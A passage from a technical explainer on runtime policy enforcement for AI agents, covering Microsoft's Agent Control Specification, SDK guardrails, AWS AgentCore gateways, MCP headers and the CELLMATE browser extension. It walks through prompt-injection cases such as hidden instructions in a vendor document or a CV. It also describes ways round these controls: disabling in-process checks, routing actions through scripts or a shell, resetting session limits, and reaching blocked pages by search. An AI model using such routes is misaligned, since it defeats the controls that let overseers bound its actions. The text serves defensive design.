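Because the fields have a limited number of values, a solver can check the policy against every possible record before anyone deploys it. For each security requirement, it searches for a record *r* and a verdict *v* such that

Policy(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬Requirement(*r*, *v*),

meaning that the policy gives that verdict and the requirement forbids it. If the solver finds none, the policy meets the requirement for all records. But if the model records an attacker's address as one that the user supplied, the rules will reach the wrong verdict from the wrong record. The attacker's text can still influence the model that fills in the field, though only to choose among the listed values.

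Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft the rules over ten rounds, with human review, using half of each benchmark's attacks. They then tested the rules on the other half with four models as the agent. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, and at most 0.7% did on AgentDyn. Only 3% to 11% of attacks succeeded with no defence, so there wasn't much room for improvement. With the rules in place, the share of harmless tasks the agents completed fell by 4 to 14 percentage points on AgentDojo and by up to 17 points on AgentDyn.

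The rules worked badly on unfamiliar tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent, the results were:

| Rules developed on | Tested on | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDyn | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDojo | 22.4% | 0.0% |

ActGov's rules blocked most of the useful work when they were applied to tools and tasks they hadn't been developed for. One of the main reasons to use a judge model is to handle unforeseen situations, and ActGov gives up much of that ability in return for predictable decisions.

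### The three test cases in plain English

One rule can cover both emails:

> Do not send information from a confidential file to anyone outside the company who is not on that file's list of readers. A summary or paraphrase counts as information from the file.

A judge model is well suited to catching the mistaken email (case 2), because nobody is trying to deceive it and it can compare the address with the user's request to send the file to a colleague. Dogwood's rule and cautious labels both block the noon email about the office's opening hours, but the judge can allow it because it can check that nothing in the message comes from the contract. The judge must still be told which files are confidential and who may read them. In Park and colleagues' test, four of the 13 missed prompts contained confidential business information that nobody had marked as such. Like Sapien, the judge also can't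 tell which of two permitted recipients the user meant if the user gave only a first name that both share.

In case 1, the judge could block the injected email because it breaks the company's rule or because the user asked only for a summary of the vendor's document. The judge may also recognize the confidential file's contents after the agent has reworded them, when a filter that matches exact text might miss them. But the vendor's document is part of the conversation, so the judge may read the hidden instruction too and could be persuaded by it. A label that software attaches to the confidential file doesn't depend on how persuasive the instruction is.

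For the unapproved deletion (case 3), the company might write:

> Do not delete or empty anything in the production database unless the approval system has approved that exact change. A statement in the conversation is not an approval.

The first sentence covers `truncate_table` from the day someone connects it, with no change to the policy. A judge can also recognise a `DROP TABLE` command that has two spaces in it or is added to the end of a harmless query. The second sentence closes the gap in Google's marketing example, but the judge would still have to look for evidence of an approval in a conversation, when the company's software could look it up. It would be safer to have a model decide whether a command would destroy production data and a fixed rule check for the approval record. An agent could then never get past the approval check by persuasion, but a destructive command that the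 model mistook for a harmless one would not be checked for approval.

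## One contract for several policy languages, enforced in SDKs

A program has to connect a model that recognises destructive commands to a rule that checks for an approval. It must hold the command, run the model, look up the approval, give both results to the rule, and then release or block the command. Neither a Cedar policy nor a plain-English rule specifies these steps.

Microsoft argues that the industry should standardise when to consult a policy, what information to collect and how to carry out the verdict, while leaving the choice of policy language open. It considers general-purpose policy languages mature, but they have no model of an agent loop, so each team settles these points in its own way. A company's controls end up spread across prompts, application code, classifiers and framework settings, and its security team has no single place to review them.

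The Agent Control Specification (ACS) is a contract between the policy engine and the host, which is the application that runs the agent. A company can write its rules in Cedar or Rego, or connect its own engine. This choice is useful because Cedar is better at refund limits, while a judge model is better at spotting promises in emails. However, each interception point accepts only one policy, according to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the guide to the reference engine. To apply rules in two languages to the same tool call, a company has to write a custom engine that evaluates both.

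### Eight interception points and one input

The host calls ACS at eight points:

1. `agent_startup`, before a session begins, to check the agent's configuration.
2. `input`, before the model sees the user's request.
3. `pre_model_call`, before the model receives its full context, including the tool definitions.
4. `post_model_call`, before the host acts on the model's reply.
5. `pre_tool_call`, before a tool runs, to check its name and arguments.
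6. `post_tool_call`, before a tool's result enters the model's context.
7. `output`, before the final answer reaches the user.
8. `agent_shutdown`, at the end of the session, for logging and audit.

The model and tool checks repeat on each pass through the agent's loop. The launch announcement, Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026), lists only five checkpoints, and one of them, for the agent's state, has no counterpart among the eight.

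At each point the host supplies a snapshot of what it knows, and ACS arranges the information in a standard form. The policy engine receives:

- `intervention_point`, the name of the current point.
- `policy_target`, the value to judge, such as a tool's arguments.
- `snapshot`, the host's wider context, which can include the user's role, earlier tool calls and approvals.
- `annotations`, the results of any classifiers, judge models or outside services that ACS ran before the policy.
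- `tool`, the tool's name, security labels and clearance.

The engine returns one of five verdicts. The host goes ahead on `allow`, goes ahead and records a warning on `warn`, and blocks the action on `deny`. On `escalate`, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* requires the host to consult an approval system, or to block the action if there isn't one. On `transform`, the host uses an altered version, such as an email with an account number removed. At launch, redaction was an effect that accompanied a verdict. The current version makes it a separate verdict, so a policy can redact an email or send it for approval, but not both.

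If the configuration is malformed, a required value is missing or the policy engine crashes, ACS returns a `deny` whose reason starts with `runtime_error:`. Policies may not use that prefix, so anyone reading the log can distinguish these errors from denials made by a policy.

### One email rule in Python and Node

Microsoft gives the example of an agent that may not email outsiders. A configuration file called a manifest connects the rule to an interception point. An abridged version with shorter names reads:

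```
tools:
  send_email: { clearance: internal }
policies:
  no_outside_email: { type: rego, bundle: ./policy, query: data.email.verdict }
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    tool_name_from: $.tool_call.name
    policy_target: $.tool_call.args
    policy: { id: no_outside_email }
```

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine that many companies already use to control access to servers and applications. Its language, Rego, grew out of Datalog and derives a decision from structured data such as JSON.

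Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* includes a Rego rule for such an agent, which in simplified form is:

```
default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}

verdict := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "outside_recipient"} if {
  input.tool.name == "send_email"
  endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@example.net")
}
```

Suppose the agent proposes an email to a partner at `example.net`. The Python host puts the tool's name and arguments in a snapshot and calls ACS. ACS uses the paths in the manifest to find the arguments and passes them to OPA with the tool's details. Both conditions hold, so the verdict is `deny` and the host never runs the email tool. A Node host that loads the same manifest and supplies the same snapshot gets the same verdict, because both hosts run the same Rust core and the same Rego file.

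Failing closed doesn't cover every mistake in this policy. If the manifest points to a tool name that doesn't exist, ACS denies the call. But if the email tool names its argument `recipient` instead of `to`, Rego finds no value for `to`, the rule doesn't apply, and the default allows the email. Rego doesn't treat the missing value as an error, so ACS doesn't fail closed. A default of `deny` would be safer.

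The tutorial's second rule redacts tracking codes. An email to `example.net` that contains a tracking code matches both rules, but Rego doesn't allow `verdict` to have two values at once, so the evaluation ends in an error. ACS denies the email because of that error, which happens to be the right outcome here.

### A bank with four services

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (August 2026) shows why a company might want one rule at a common checkpoint. Its demonstration agent for a bank had a well-tested check that protected important customers' deposit accounts. Developers later added loans, brokerage and client records, but none of those services called the check. All four services returned a `risk_tier` field, so one Rego rule at `post_tool_call` could withhold sensitive records coming from any of them.

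On 72 test prompts, the rate of authorisation violations was 8% at first, 6% with a more defensive prompt and 0% with the Rego rule. None of the three versions mishandled legitimate requests. These were synthetic tests of the company's own demonstration, and a rule that tests the right field should score zero. The rule also treats a record without a `risk_tier` as standard, so if developers add a fifth service and forget the field, its records go unprotected, much as the loans did.

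A second problem was that some users pressured the agent by claiming authority that nobody had verified, and there was no field a rule could test to detect this. Microsoft used a classifier for these requests and compared it with a stricter prompt on 120 new cases. Both eliminated the observed violations, but the stricter prompt mishandled legitimate requests in 47% of cases, compared with 27% for the classifier. The original agent's rate was also 27%, so the classifier caused no measured increase, although the agent was already failing many legitimate customers.

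### Version and adoption

The specification is in public preview at version 0.3.1-beta, and Microsoft warns that details may change before general release. It is the policy layer of version 5.0 of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which also handles agents' identities and audit logs.

KPMG and Aviatrix, a network-security company, took part in a private preview, and CrewAI, which makes a popular agent framework, has endorsed the specification. Geordie, a security vendor, can import and export ACS policies, though its customers still manage controls mainly through its own product. Endorsements and import/export support are weaker evidence than companies running agents under the specification. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites no production deployments of the toolkit. It also notes that one maintainer makes most of the contributions and that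 the project hasn't made its promised move to an independent foundation.

A competing project is also abbreviated ACS. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* reports that its coordinators include staff of Zenity, a security company. Developers therefore need to check which project a product means when it is described as "supporting ACS".

### The three test cases at their interception points

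| Case | Point | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Injected email | `post_tool_call`, when the document arrives | Injection detector | `transform`, removing the hidden text |
| 1. Injected email | `pre_tool_call`, before the email goes | Labels and recipient | `deny` |
| 2. Mistaken email | `pre_tool_call` | Labels and recipient | `deny` |
| 3. Unapproved deletion | `pre_tool_call` | Target and approval record | `escalate` |

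The injected email (case 1) meets two checks. A detector can read the vendor's document before the model does, and if it misses the hidden instruction, the rule on the outgoing email still applies. That rule also stops the mistaken email (case 2):

```
verdict := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "confidential_to_outsider"} if {
  input.tool.name == "send_email"
  "confidential" in input.snapshot.ifc.source_labels
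  not endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@example.com")
}
```

When the agent reads a confidential file, the policy at `post_tool_call` can return labels for the host to store with the contents. The host has to supply those labels again when the agent proposes an email. The manifest's `clearance` field can't replace the check on the recipient, because `send_email` has the same clearance whether the email goes to a colleague or a competitor.

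For the unapproved deletion (case 3), the policy returns `escalate` unless the snapshot contains an approval for that table. When the result is `escalate`, the host pauses the agent and asks a manager.

A policy at the `output` point can prevent some harms that involve no tool call. For example, it can redact one customer's address before the agent shows it in another customer's chat. If the reply is streamed, the host has to collect all of it before the check, or the other customer may already have read the address. An output check wouldn't help with the hidden line in the CV, because a recommendation to interview the candidate looks like any other answer, so a detector has to catch that line when the CV arrives.

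### What the specification leaves to the host

ACS keeps no memory between calls. This makes it easy to run and test, because the same manifest, snapshot and detector results always produce the same verdict. It also means the host has to handle most of the difficult parts of stateful and label-based policies.

Suppose a company runs the confidential-email rule in two agents. The Python host tracks labels, but the Node host passes only the tool call. After both agents read the same confidential file, the rule stops the Python agent from emailing it to an outsider. The Node agent can still send it, because its snapshot lacks `source_labels` and the default is `allow`. Microsoft tests that its SDKs return identical verdicts for identical snapshots, but those tests don't show whether two applications build the same snapshot from the same events.

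How the host tracks labels also determines whether the rule blocks the noon email about opening hours. The host must mark each approval as used before it checks the next deletion, or two deletions proposed in parallel could both go through on one approval. Dogwood's engine does keep the history itself.

Finally, the host has to call ACS at every relevant point and obey the verdict. The engine only returns `deny` as a value, so a host with a bug could ignore it.

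### The hooks that SDKs already offer

Hosts can connect ACS to an agent through hooks, the places where an SDK lets developers run their own code. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, developers can attach functions called tool guardrails to a tool. A guardrail that runs before the tool can let the call continue, skip it and give the model a message, or stop with an error. One that runs afterwards can replace the output. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also describes checks on the user's request and the final answer, and a way to pause a run until a person or a policy approves a sensitive action.

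Tool guardrails cover only the functions that developers define. According to OpenAI's documentation, they don't run for tools the company hosts, for the built-in computer, shell and patch tools, or when one agent hands a conversation to another. A guardrail on a `drop_table` function therefore doesn't stop an agent from deleting the table through the shell tool.

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK has permission rules for particular tools and a `PreToolUse` hook, which can allow a call, deny it or ask the user. Text replies bypass these hooks, according to ADLC's *Known Limitations*, which documents a third-party set of controls for Claude Code and cites Anthropic's documentation on this point. LangChain, another widely used framework, has middleware that can wrap each tool call in a function and decide whether to run it. Microsoft (2026) lists further mechanisms, such as task decorators in CrewAI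 and plug-ins in Google's Agent Development Kit.

All of these can block an email to an outsider, but for each one a developer has to find the recipient in a different object, return the refusal in a different format and work around different gaps. A company with agents in three frameworks has three versions of the rule to update when its list of approved domains changes. Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* addresses this with adapters that translate the hooks of more than ten frameworks into a common form.

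An adapter removes the need to rewrite the rule, but it can't intercept a call that the framework doesn't expose. ACS relies on each framework's hooks, so the same policy file can protect an agent less well in one framework than in another.

The verdicts don't always match either. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a plug-in that applies the toolkit's rules in Strands, an agent SDK from AWS. The plug-in can allow a call, deny it, or "steer" the agent with guidance instead of blocking the call, but ACS has no separate verdict for steering.

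### A check inside the application it guards

An SDK check has access to more information than almost any other check because it runs where the agent's program keeps the user's request, the conversation, every tool result and the logged-in user's identity. Before the agent sends an email, the check can compare the recipient with the user's original words, and if it blocks the email, it can return the reason to the model. Evaluating the rules is also fast. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which describes the toolkit before it adopted ACS, gives a time of under 0.1 milliseconds, excluding detectors and judge models, which take much longer.

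The check's position is also its main weakness. Siddique (2026), in *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, explains that the toolkit adds its checks as middleware in the same process as the agent. Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, but code in the same process has no strong barrier around it. An agent that can run arbitrary code in that process, or edit the manifest before the next session, may be able to disable the check. Rubinlake reports that independent testers who examined the toolkit's code published 15 ways to bypass it. Microsoft says that the toolkit doesn't isolate agents at the operating-system level, and recommends adding containers and network restrictions.

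A developer can also leave the check out by accident. Microsoft's limitations page describes a version in which an application could import the toolkit without loading any policies. Every action would then go ahead while the dashboard showed the agent as "governed". Strict mode avoids this by denying actions by default.

Even a correct installation protects only one application. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* points out that a company can't guarantee that every agent process loads the policy, and that a vendor's agent may reach the same tools without it. Aviatrix sells network controls, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is sound because a rule in the Python agent doesn't restrict another program that has the same database password.

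### Compiling one source for several enforcement points

ACS runs the same engine inside every host. The alternative is to write a policy once and translate it into the form each enforcement point already accepts. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the Semantic Router language, which companies use to choose which model answers a request.

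A policy in this language defines signals, such as a classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to be a jailbreak attempt (a prompt meant to defeat a model's safety training). It sets a threshold for each signal and arranges the results in a decision tree. Suppose a company lowers its jailbreak threshold from 0.8 to 0.75, and three teams maintain separate checks for the model gateway, the agent and the tools. One team may miss the change. With a compiler, the company changes one line and regenerates all three checks.

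The paper is a position paper with prototypes, and the proposed outputs had reached very different stages by March 2026:

| Output | Status |
|---|---|
| Settings for a gateway that routes requests to models | In production |
| Decision code for LangGraph and settings for OpenClaw, two agent platforms | Prototypes, not tested on production workloads |
| Checks on messages in MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents | Generated, but not connected to a running server |
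| Network rules and other settings for Kubernetes, which manages software containers | Valid files, though one proposed extension needs another project to adopt it |
| Settings for network equipment | Well formed, but not tested on a live server |

The compiler checks that every input reaches a decision and that every signal and model named in the policy exists. It also checks for branches that can never apply and branches that conflict. For exact conditions, such as a user's permissions or a keyword, it can check every case. For signals that measure similarity of meaning, the result depends on assumptions about the embedding model, which represents text as points in space. The compiler's guarantees are weakest for jailbreak and personal-data classifiers, which can only be tested, and policies against injection and leakage often depend on these classifiers.

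Chen and colleagues also put the same hash, a short fingerprint of the source, in every output. Comparing the hashes can reveal an output that someone forgot to update. Matching hashes don't prove that the generated programs behave the same way, and in some respects the programs can't. A Kubernetes network rule can list the addresses an agent may contact, but it can't check an email for personal data. OpenClaw has no equivalent of one of the language's main constructs, which chooses between competing signals. The language also doesn't store state, so a rule such as "one deletion per approval" still depends on the surrounding application, as it does with ACS.

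However, compiled policies can apply where a host can't call a policy engine. For example, Kubernetes would apply a generated network rule to everything in the agent's container, including programs whose developers never installed an SDK check.

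## Enforcing policies in gateways

A gateway can protect an agent whose developers never installed a check, provided that the agent's traffic has to pass through the gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* argues for its gateway mainly on the grounds that the check runs outside the agent's code, so it works the same way however a developer built the agent. But a gateway can base its decisions only on the traffic, and different kinds of traffic contain different information.

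### Model traffic and tool traffic

An agent's program exchanges prompts and replies with the model. It also exchanges calls and results with tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A gateway can sit between the program and the model or between the program and the tools.

| Threat | Gateway for model traffic | Gateway for tool traffic |
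|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Can scan text from any tool before the model reads it | Can scan results only from tools connected to the gateway |
| Data leakage | Can find sensitive text on its way to the model's provider or in an answer | Can find sensitive text in a call, such as the body of an email |
| Unsafe tool use | Can read the call that the model proposes | Can read the call that the agent makes, and refuse to forward it |

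A gateway between the agent and the model receives more of the agent's activity, because the agent sends every tool's result back to the model. This includes the output of commands that ran on the agent's own machine. Google's judge model works on this traffic, so it can compare a call with the user's request. Coverage also depends on the gateway's settings. By default, the request check in agentgateway, a gateway product, covers the system prompt, messages and tool results, but not the arguments of tool calls.

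Model traffic doesn't include everything an agent does. If the agent writes a script that sends twenty emails, the model's reply contains the script but not the emails. A tool gateway would receive all twenty emails if the script had to send them through a connected tool, but it wouldn't receive the user's request unless the application passed it on.

According to AWS, Amazon's AgentCore Gateway can handle tool calls, model calls and calls between agents at a single address. It can only handle the calls that the agent sends there.

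### One call through AgentCore Gateway

Suppose a company uses the Dogwood rule that forbids an agent from emailing outsiders once it has read a confidential file. The agent has read such a file and now proposes an email to an outsider.

1. **Authentication.** The agent's program sends the call with an access token and a session identifier. The gateway uses the token to establish who is calling.
2. **History.** The policy engine looks up earlier events in that session and finds the read.
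3. **Evaluation.** The engine evaluates the active policies. The prohibition applies, so the verdict is a denial.
4. **Refusal or forwarding.** The gateway refuses the email. If the policies had allowed it, the gateway would have passed the call to the email tool.
5. **Recording.** The engine adds the refusal to the session's history as an error event.

The gateway also authenticates itself to the tool. AWS lets administrators give each tool its own credentials, kept in a separate store. This matters for coverage because an agent without credentials for the email service can reach it only through the gateway.

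A Cedar rule at the gateway can also call a detector, which returns a score from 0 to 1, and compare the score with a threshold. *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026) tested a rule against violent messages with a threshold of 0.2. On model traffic, the rule blocked an English threat every time but a Japanese one only three times out of four.

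Jinno also tried to cover two model providers with one rule. AWS accepted the rule, but the gateway then refused every request to one of the providers, including harmless ones, because the engine couldn't find the text it was supposed to check. Blocking these requests was safer than letting them through unchecked. The fix was to write the rule twice, once for each provider, even though there was only one gateway and one policy language.

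### Trying a policy before enforcing it

A new rule can block legitimate work, so AWS lets a company run it in log-only mode first. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings, one that turns off enforcement for the whole policy engine and one that turns it off for a single policy while the others stay enforced.

The most useful measurement is the number of "decision flips", meaning requests on which the trial policy would have changed the verdict. If a new prohibition causes no flips in two weeks, enforcing it probably won't disrupt current traffic. But the lack of flips may also mean that a mistake keeps the prohibition from ever applying, so the company should test it with a few requests it ought to block.

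The measurement can't show what will break when a company tightens its permissions, because the engine tests each trial policy alongside the active ones. Suppose a company wants to replace a broad email permission with a narrow one. While the broad permission is active, the engine already allows everything the narrow one would allow, so the count of changed verdicts stays at zero.

Log-only mode helps in choosing thresholds for detectors. AWS recommends collecting scores from days or weeks of real traffic, then checking them against examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

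### Whose history the gateway checks

The caller decides what counts as a session. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* requires the application to generate a session identifier and send it with every request. If a policy engine contains a temporal policy, a request without that identifier fails.

On a gateway with authentication, AWS ties the session to the caller's identity, so users who send the same identifier have separate histories. Without authentication, they share one history, and AWS describes temporal policies on such a gateway as "advisory only".

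The history must also carry over when a request passes through several services. A user's request might go through the gateway to an agent, which then calls a tool through the gateway again. AWS puts the session identifier and the original caller's identity in a signed workload token that lasts 15 minutes, and its own services renew the token and pass it on. If the request goes through other infrastructure, such as a company's own Kubernetes cluster, the company has to write code that forwards the token. AWS warns that temporal policies work only if the token stays with the request the whole way. Temporal policies also don't control requests between a gateway and an agent in different AWS accounts or regions.

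The choice of session changes what a rule blocks. With one session per conversation, which AWS recommends for most uses, an agent can still save notes from a confidential file in one conversation and email them to an outsider in the next. With one session per user, the rule would block that email, but it would also block the user's unrelated emails to outsiders for the rest of the day. Broad sessions also have a practical drawback, because the engine handles only one authorisation request at a time in each session.

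Limits also apply only within a session. If an agent is capped at three transfers per session, the count restarts at zero in a new session. Companies should therefore have trusted application code, not the agent, issue session identifiers. AgentCore has separate rate limits that can apply to each user, according to Classmethod's *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*. These count units such as requests and tokens, so they can slow a runaway agent but can't add up the money it has spent.

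AWS also invalidates the engine's open sessions when an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, so each application has to start a new session with an empty history. Losing unused approvals is inconvenient but safe. However, the record that an agent read a confidential file is also lost, while the file's contents may remain in the agent's conversation. An application whose rules depend on that record should start a new conversation along with the new session.

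### Quotas

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Temporal policies per engine | 25 |
| Temporal operators per policy | 3 |
| Longest window for a temporal condition | 24 hours |
| Policies of all kinds per engine | 1,000 |
| Size of one policy | 10 KB |
| Tool calls and tool listings per gateway | 200 a second, adjustable |

The first three figures come from AWS's documentation on temporal policies and were the same on 10 August and 1 September 2026. The others come from AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

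Twenty-five temporal policies should be enough for one agent, since AWS's private-banking example has only seven requirements. They might not be enough for a company that wants all its agents to share an engine. The company could create more engines, but it would then have to keep the common rules identical across them.

The 24-hour window is the more serious restriction. Brooker's shop allows one refund per order. Dogwood can express that rule easily, but AgentCore can enforce it only within one session and one day. If a customer asks for a second refund a week later, the gateway has no record of the first, so the shop still needs to check its order database.

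### What the new MCP headers tell a gateway

Before the MCP specification of 28 July 2026, a gateway had to parse the body of a request to find out which tool the agent was calling. The specification puts that information in HTTP headers, which precede the body. `Mcp-Method` gives the operation, such as `tools/call`, and `Mcp-Name` gives the tool. InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) explains that a gateway can now route, limit and meter agents' traffic without opening the body.

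Both headers repeat information from the body, so a gateway could approve the tool named in the header while the server runs a different one named in the body. The specification therefore treats a mismatch as an error, according to TrueFoundry, which sells gateways. Zuplo, another vendor, notes that a server must also reject a request that lacks a required header. A gateway that decides from the headers alone relies on every server behind it to make these checks.

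The headers don't contain the tool's arguments. In a sample request from the Agentic AI Foundation, a header names the tool `fast_echo`, but the message to echo is in the body. A gateway could use the header to block all calls to `drop_table`, but it would have to read the body to let an agent delete only one approved table (case 3). It would also have to read the body to detect the injected and mistaken emails (cases 1 and 2), because the header contains `send_email` whoever the recipient is.

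A gateway must still decrypt traffic to read the headers, because HTTPS encrypts them along with the body. The headers also apply only to MCP over HTTP. If an agent instead starts an MCP server on its own machine and exchanges messages with it directly, a network gateway receives none of them.

The same release dropped MCP's own sessions, which used to begin with a handshake and carry an identifier. This makes it easier to spread traffic across many servers, but a gateway can no longer rely on the protocol to group an agent's calls. Rules about sequences of calls therefore need a separate identifier, like the one AWS requires.

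### Inspecting prompts for sensitive data

Companies used network gateways to look for sensitive data long before they had agents. Data loss prevention products search outgoing traffic for things like card numbers. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) describes extending this to AI chat services, which at launch were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. Cloudflare designed the extension for employees typing into a website, but the method shows what inspection at a network gateway involves.

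When an employee submits a prompt, Cloudflare's network receives the HTTPS request and identifies the application and the action, such as sending a prompt to ChatGPT. This step requires knowledge of each service, because chat websites use different, undocumented formats. The system then extracts the prompt and later reassembles the reply, which arrives in fragments. Several models classify the text by topic, and the policy uses both the topic and the employee's identity.

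The classification separates what a prompt contains from what it asks for. "My address is 123 Main Street" contains personal data, while "Tell me Jane Doe's address" requests it. A company could let only its human-resources staff request personal data. The distinction would also be useful for agents, because a request for personal data can cause a leak even if the request itself contains nothing sensitive.

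Cloudflare reports that Llama 3 70B, one of the three classifiers it used at launch, sometimes failed to follow its instructions, and that text in the prompt could mislead it about whether the prompt contained personal data. When a model fails, the system can use the categories it gave to similar past prompts.

Encryption limits this kind of inspection more than the classifiers do. The gateway has to decrypt the traffic, so the company must install a certificate that makes its devices trust the gateway. Some applications accept only their own service's certificate, and companies often exempt sensitive sites such as banks. In those cases the gateway can identify the service a device is contacting but can't read what the device sends. If a program encrypts a file before sending it, decrypting the connection reveals only the encrypted file. If an agent copies a confidential file into a report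 on the same laptop, no traffic crosses the network for the gateway to inspect.

### Gateway or SDK

| | Gateway | SDK check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every agent whose traffic must pass through it | Agents whose developers installed it, for calls the framework exposes |
| Context | Calls, results and identity; the conversation too if it carries model traffic | The conversation, the program's variables and any labels |
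| Tampering | Runs in a separate system that the agent can't modify | Runs in the agent's own process |
| Administration | One team can change a rule for every agent | Each application has to load the new policy |
| Delay | A network trip plus the check | The check alone |

Published figures don't show whether enforcing policies in a gateway adds more delay than enforcing them in an SDK. Microsoft reports a delay of under 0.1 milliseconds for rules in its SDK toolkit. AWS provides a metric for the time its gateway spends on temporal policies, but its documentation gives no typical value. Cloudflare expected its classifiers to take less than a second in most cases. A detector or judge model would take about as long in an SDK as in a gateway, so the type of check probably affects the delay more than where it runs.

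Checks on answers cause the most noticeable delay. In Jinno's test, a rule that withheld answers containing an email address made the gateway hold a reply for about ten seconds and then release it all at once instead of streaming it bit by bit. With another provider, the gateway couldn't reassemble the streamed reply and refused it. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a compromise in which the gateway checks a streamed reply in batches of, for example, 50 tokens. This shortens the wait but might miss a leak that only becomes clear over several paragraphs.

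A gateway covers tools more reliably than a check that each service has to call. In Microsoft's demonstration bank, the services that developers added later never called the existing check. If the agent could have reached those services only through a gateway that denies requests by default, it couldn't have used any of them until someone wrote a permission. But the company has to close the other routes to its tools, and a gateway outage can stop every agent at once.

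AWS is adding more controls at this central point. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that in December 2026 AWS previewed separate identities for agents and spending limits on models. *AWS re:Invent* (Faisal, 2026) describes a third product, Greenlight, as a service that keeps agents within limits the company sets.

Context favors the SDK. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document and a contract, then emails the contract to an outside address. In one run the user supplies the address, and in another it comes from hidden text in the document. The tool gateway receives the same calls in the same order both times, so a rule based on those calls has to allow both emails or block both. FORGE can distinguish them because it runs inside the application and traces the address to its source. A gateway that also carries model traffic could search the conversation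 for the address, but it would have to infer which text the model relied on.

An application could attach its labels to each call for the gateway to check. The gateway would then depend on the application to label data correctly, which removes part of the reason for checking calls outside the application. Without labels, a cautiously configured gateway will block the noon message about opening hours.

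## Enforcing policies in browsers

An agent without an email tool can still send email by opening a webmail site and clicking "Send". A gateway for tool calls then has no `send_email` call to allow or refuse. The agent only clicks, types and scrolls, and the same click can open an email on one page and delete it on another.

A company's rule concerns a meaningful action, such as deleting an email, but the enforcement point receives a low-level operation, such as a click at a certain position. Security researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that allows clicks only at coordinates (246, 1023). Such a rule makes no sense, because what lies at that position depends on the website, the state of the page and the screen's resolution.

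Rules about navigation don't reliably keep an agent off a page either. When the researchers stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. To block a page with such rules, someone would have to list every sequence of actions that leads to it.

### How CELLMATE turns clicks into actions

CELLMATE, a research system developed mainly at the University of California, San Diego, checks the HTTP requests that a browser sends when an agent clicks. Browsers use these requests to fetch pages from websites and to send data to them. If an agent adds a login key to an account on GitLab, a site for managing code, the browser sends a request to the same address on GitLab's server whichever buttons the agent used.

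A Chrome extension intercepts every request from the agent's browser session and allows or blocks it. It works with any agent because it requires no changes to the agent. It runs inside the browser, so unlike a network gateway, it doesn't have to decrypt traffic.

The extension still has to know what each request does. Meng and colleagues propose that websites publish an agent sitemap, a file that maps requests to named actions. Part of their sitemap for Amazon looks like this:

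| HTTP request | Action |
|---|---|
| `GET /gp/cart/view.html*` | `ViewCart` |
| `POST /cart*` | `UpdateCart` |
| `POST /checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*` | `PlaceOrder` |

An entry can also list arguments and where to find them. For example, the request that places an order doesn't include the order total, so the sitemap records where the total appears on the checkout page.

Each policy allows one of the named actions, denies it, or allows it under a condition. A website's developers, a company's administrators or another trusted party writes these policies in advance, and a language model chooses among them for each task. The model receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the policies, so text on a web page can't influence its choice.

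### A purchase below 50 dollars

Suppose a user asks an agent to look at an Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50. The relevant policy, in simplified form, is:

```
{ "name": "purchase_amount_leq",
  "effect": "condition",
  "actions": ["PlaceOrder"],
  "condition": "totalAmount <= maxAmount" }
```

1. The model works out from the request that the agent needs Amazon and no other site.
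2. From Amazon's policies, it selects one for viewing the cart and one for limiting a purchase, and sets `maxAmount` to 50.
3. The user sees the selected policies in a dialog and confirms or changes them. They then stay fixed unless the user changes them.
4. The agent opens the checkout page, and the extension reads the total, say $47. It has to save this number, because the page disappears before the browser sends the order.
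5. The agent clicks the order button. The extension recognises the request as `PlaceOrder`, compares 47 with 50 and lets the request through. It would have blocked an order for $62.

The selected policies don't include `UpdateCart`, so a hijacked agent couldn't add anything to the cart. The user said "under $50", but the policy also permits an order of exactly $50.

The rule has two further weaknesses that a rule on a well-designed purchasing tool might avoid. An agent could change a quantity and place the order before the page shows the new total, so the extension would check the old total. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk by slowing the agent down between actions. The agent could also place two orders of $49 each. CELLMATE can count matching requests, so the policy can limit the agent to one order, but someone has to ask for that limit.

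### How well CELLMATE works

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 tasks. The figures are the shares of tasks for which each model chose exactly the right policies:

| Type of site | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 149 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Travel | 36 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Version control | 24 | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% |

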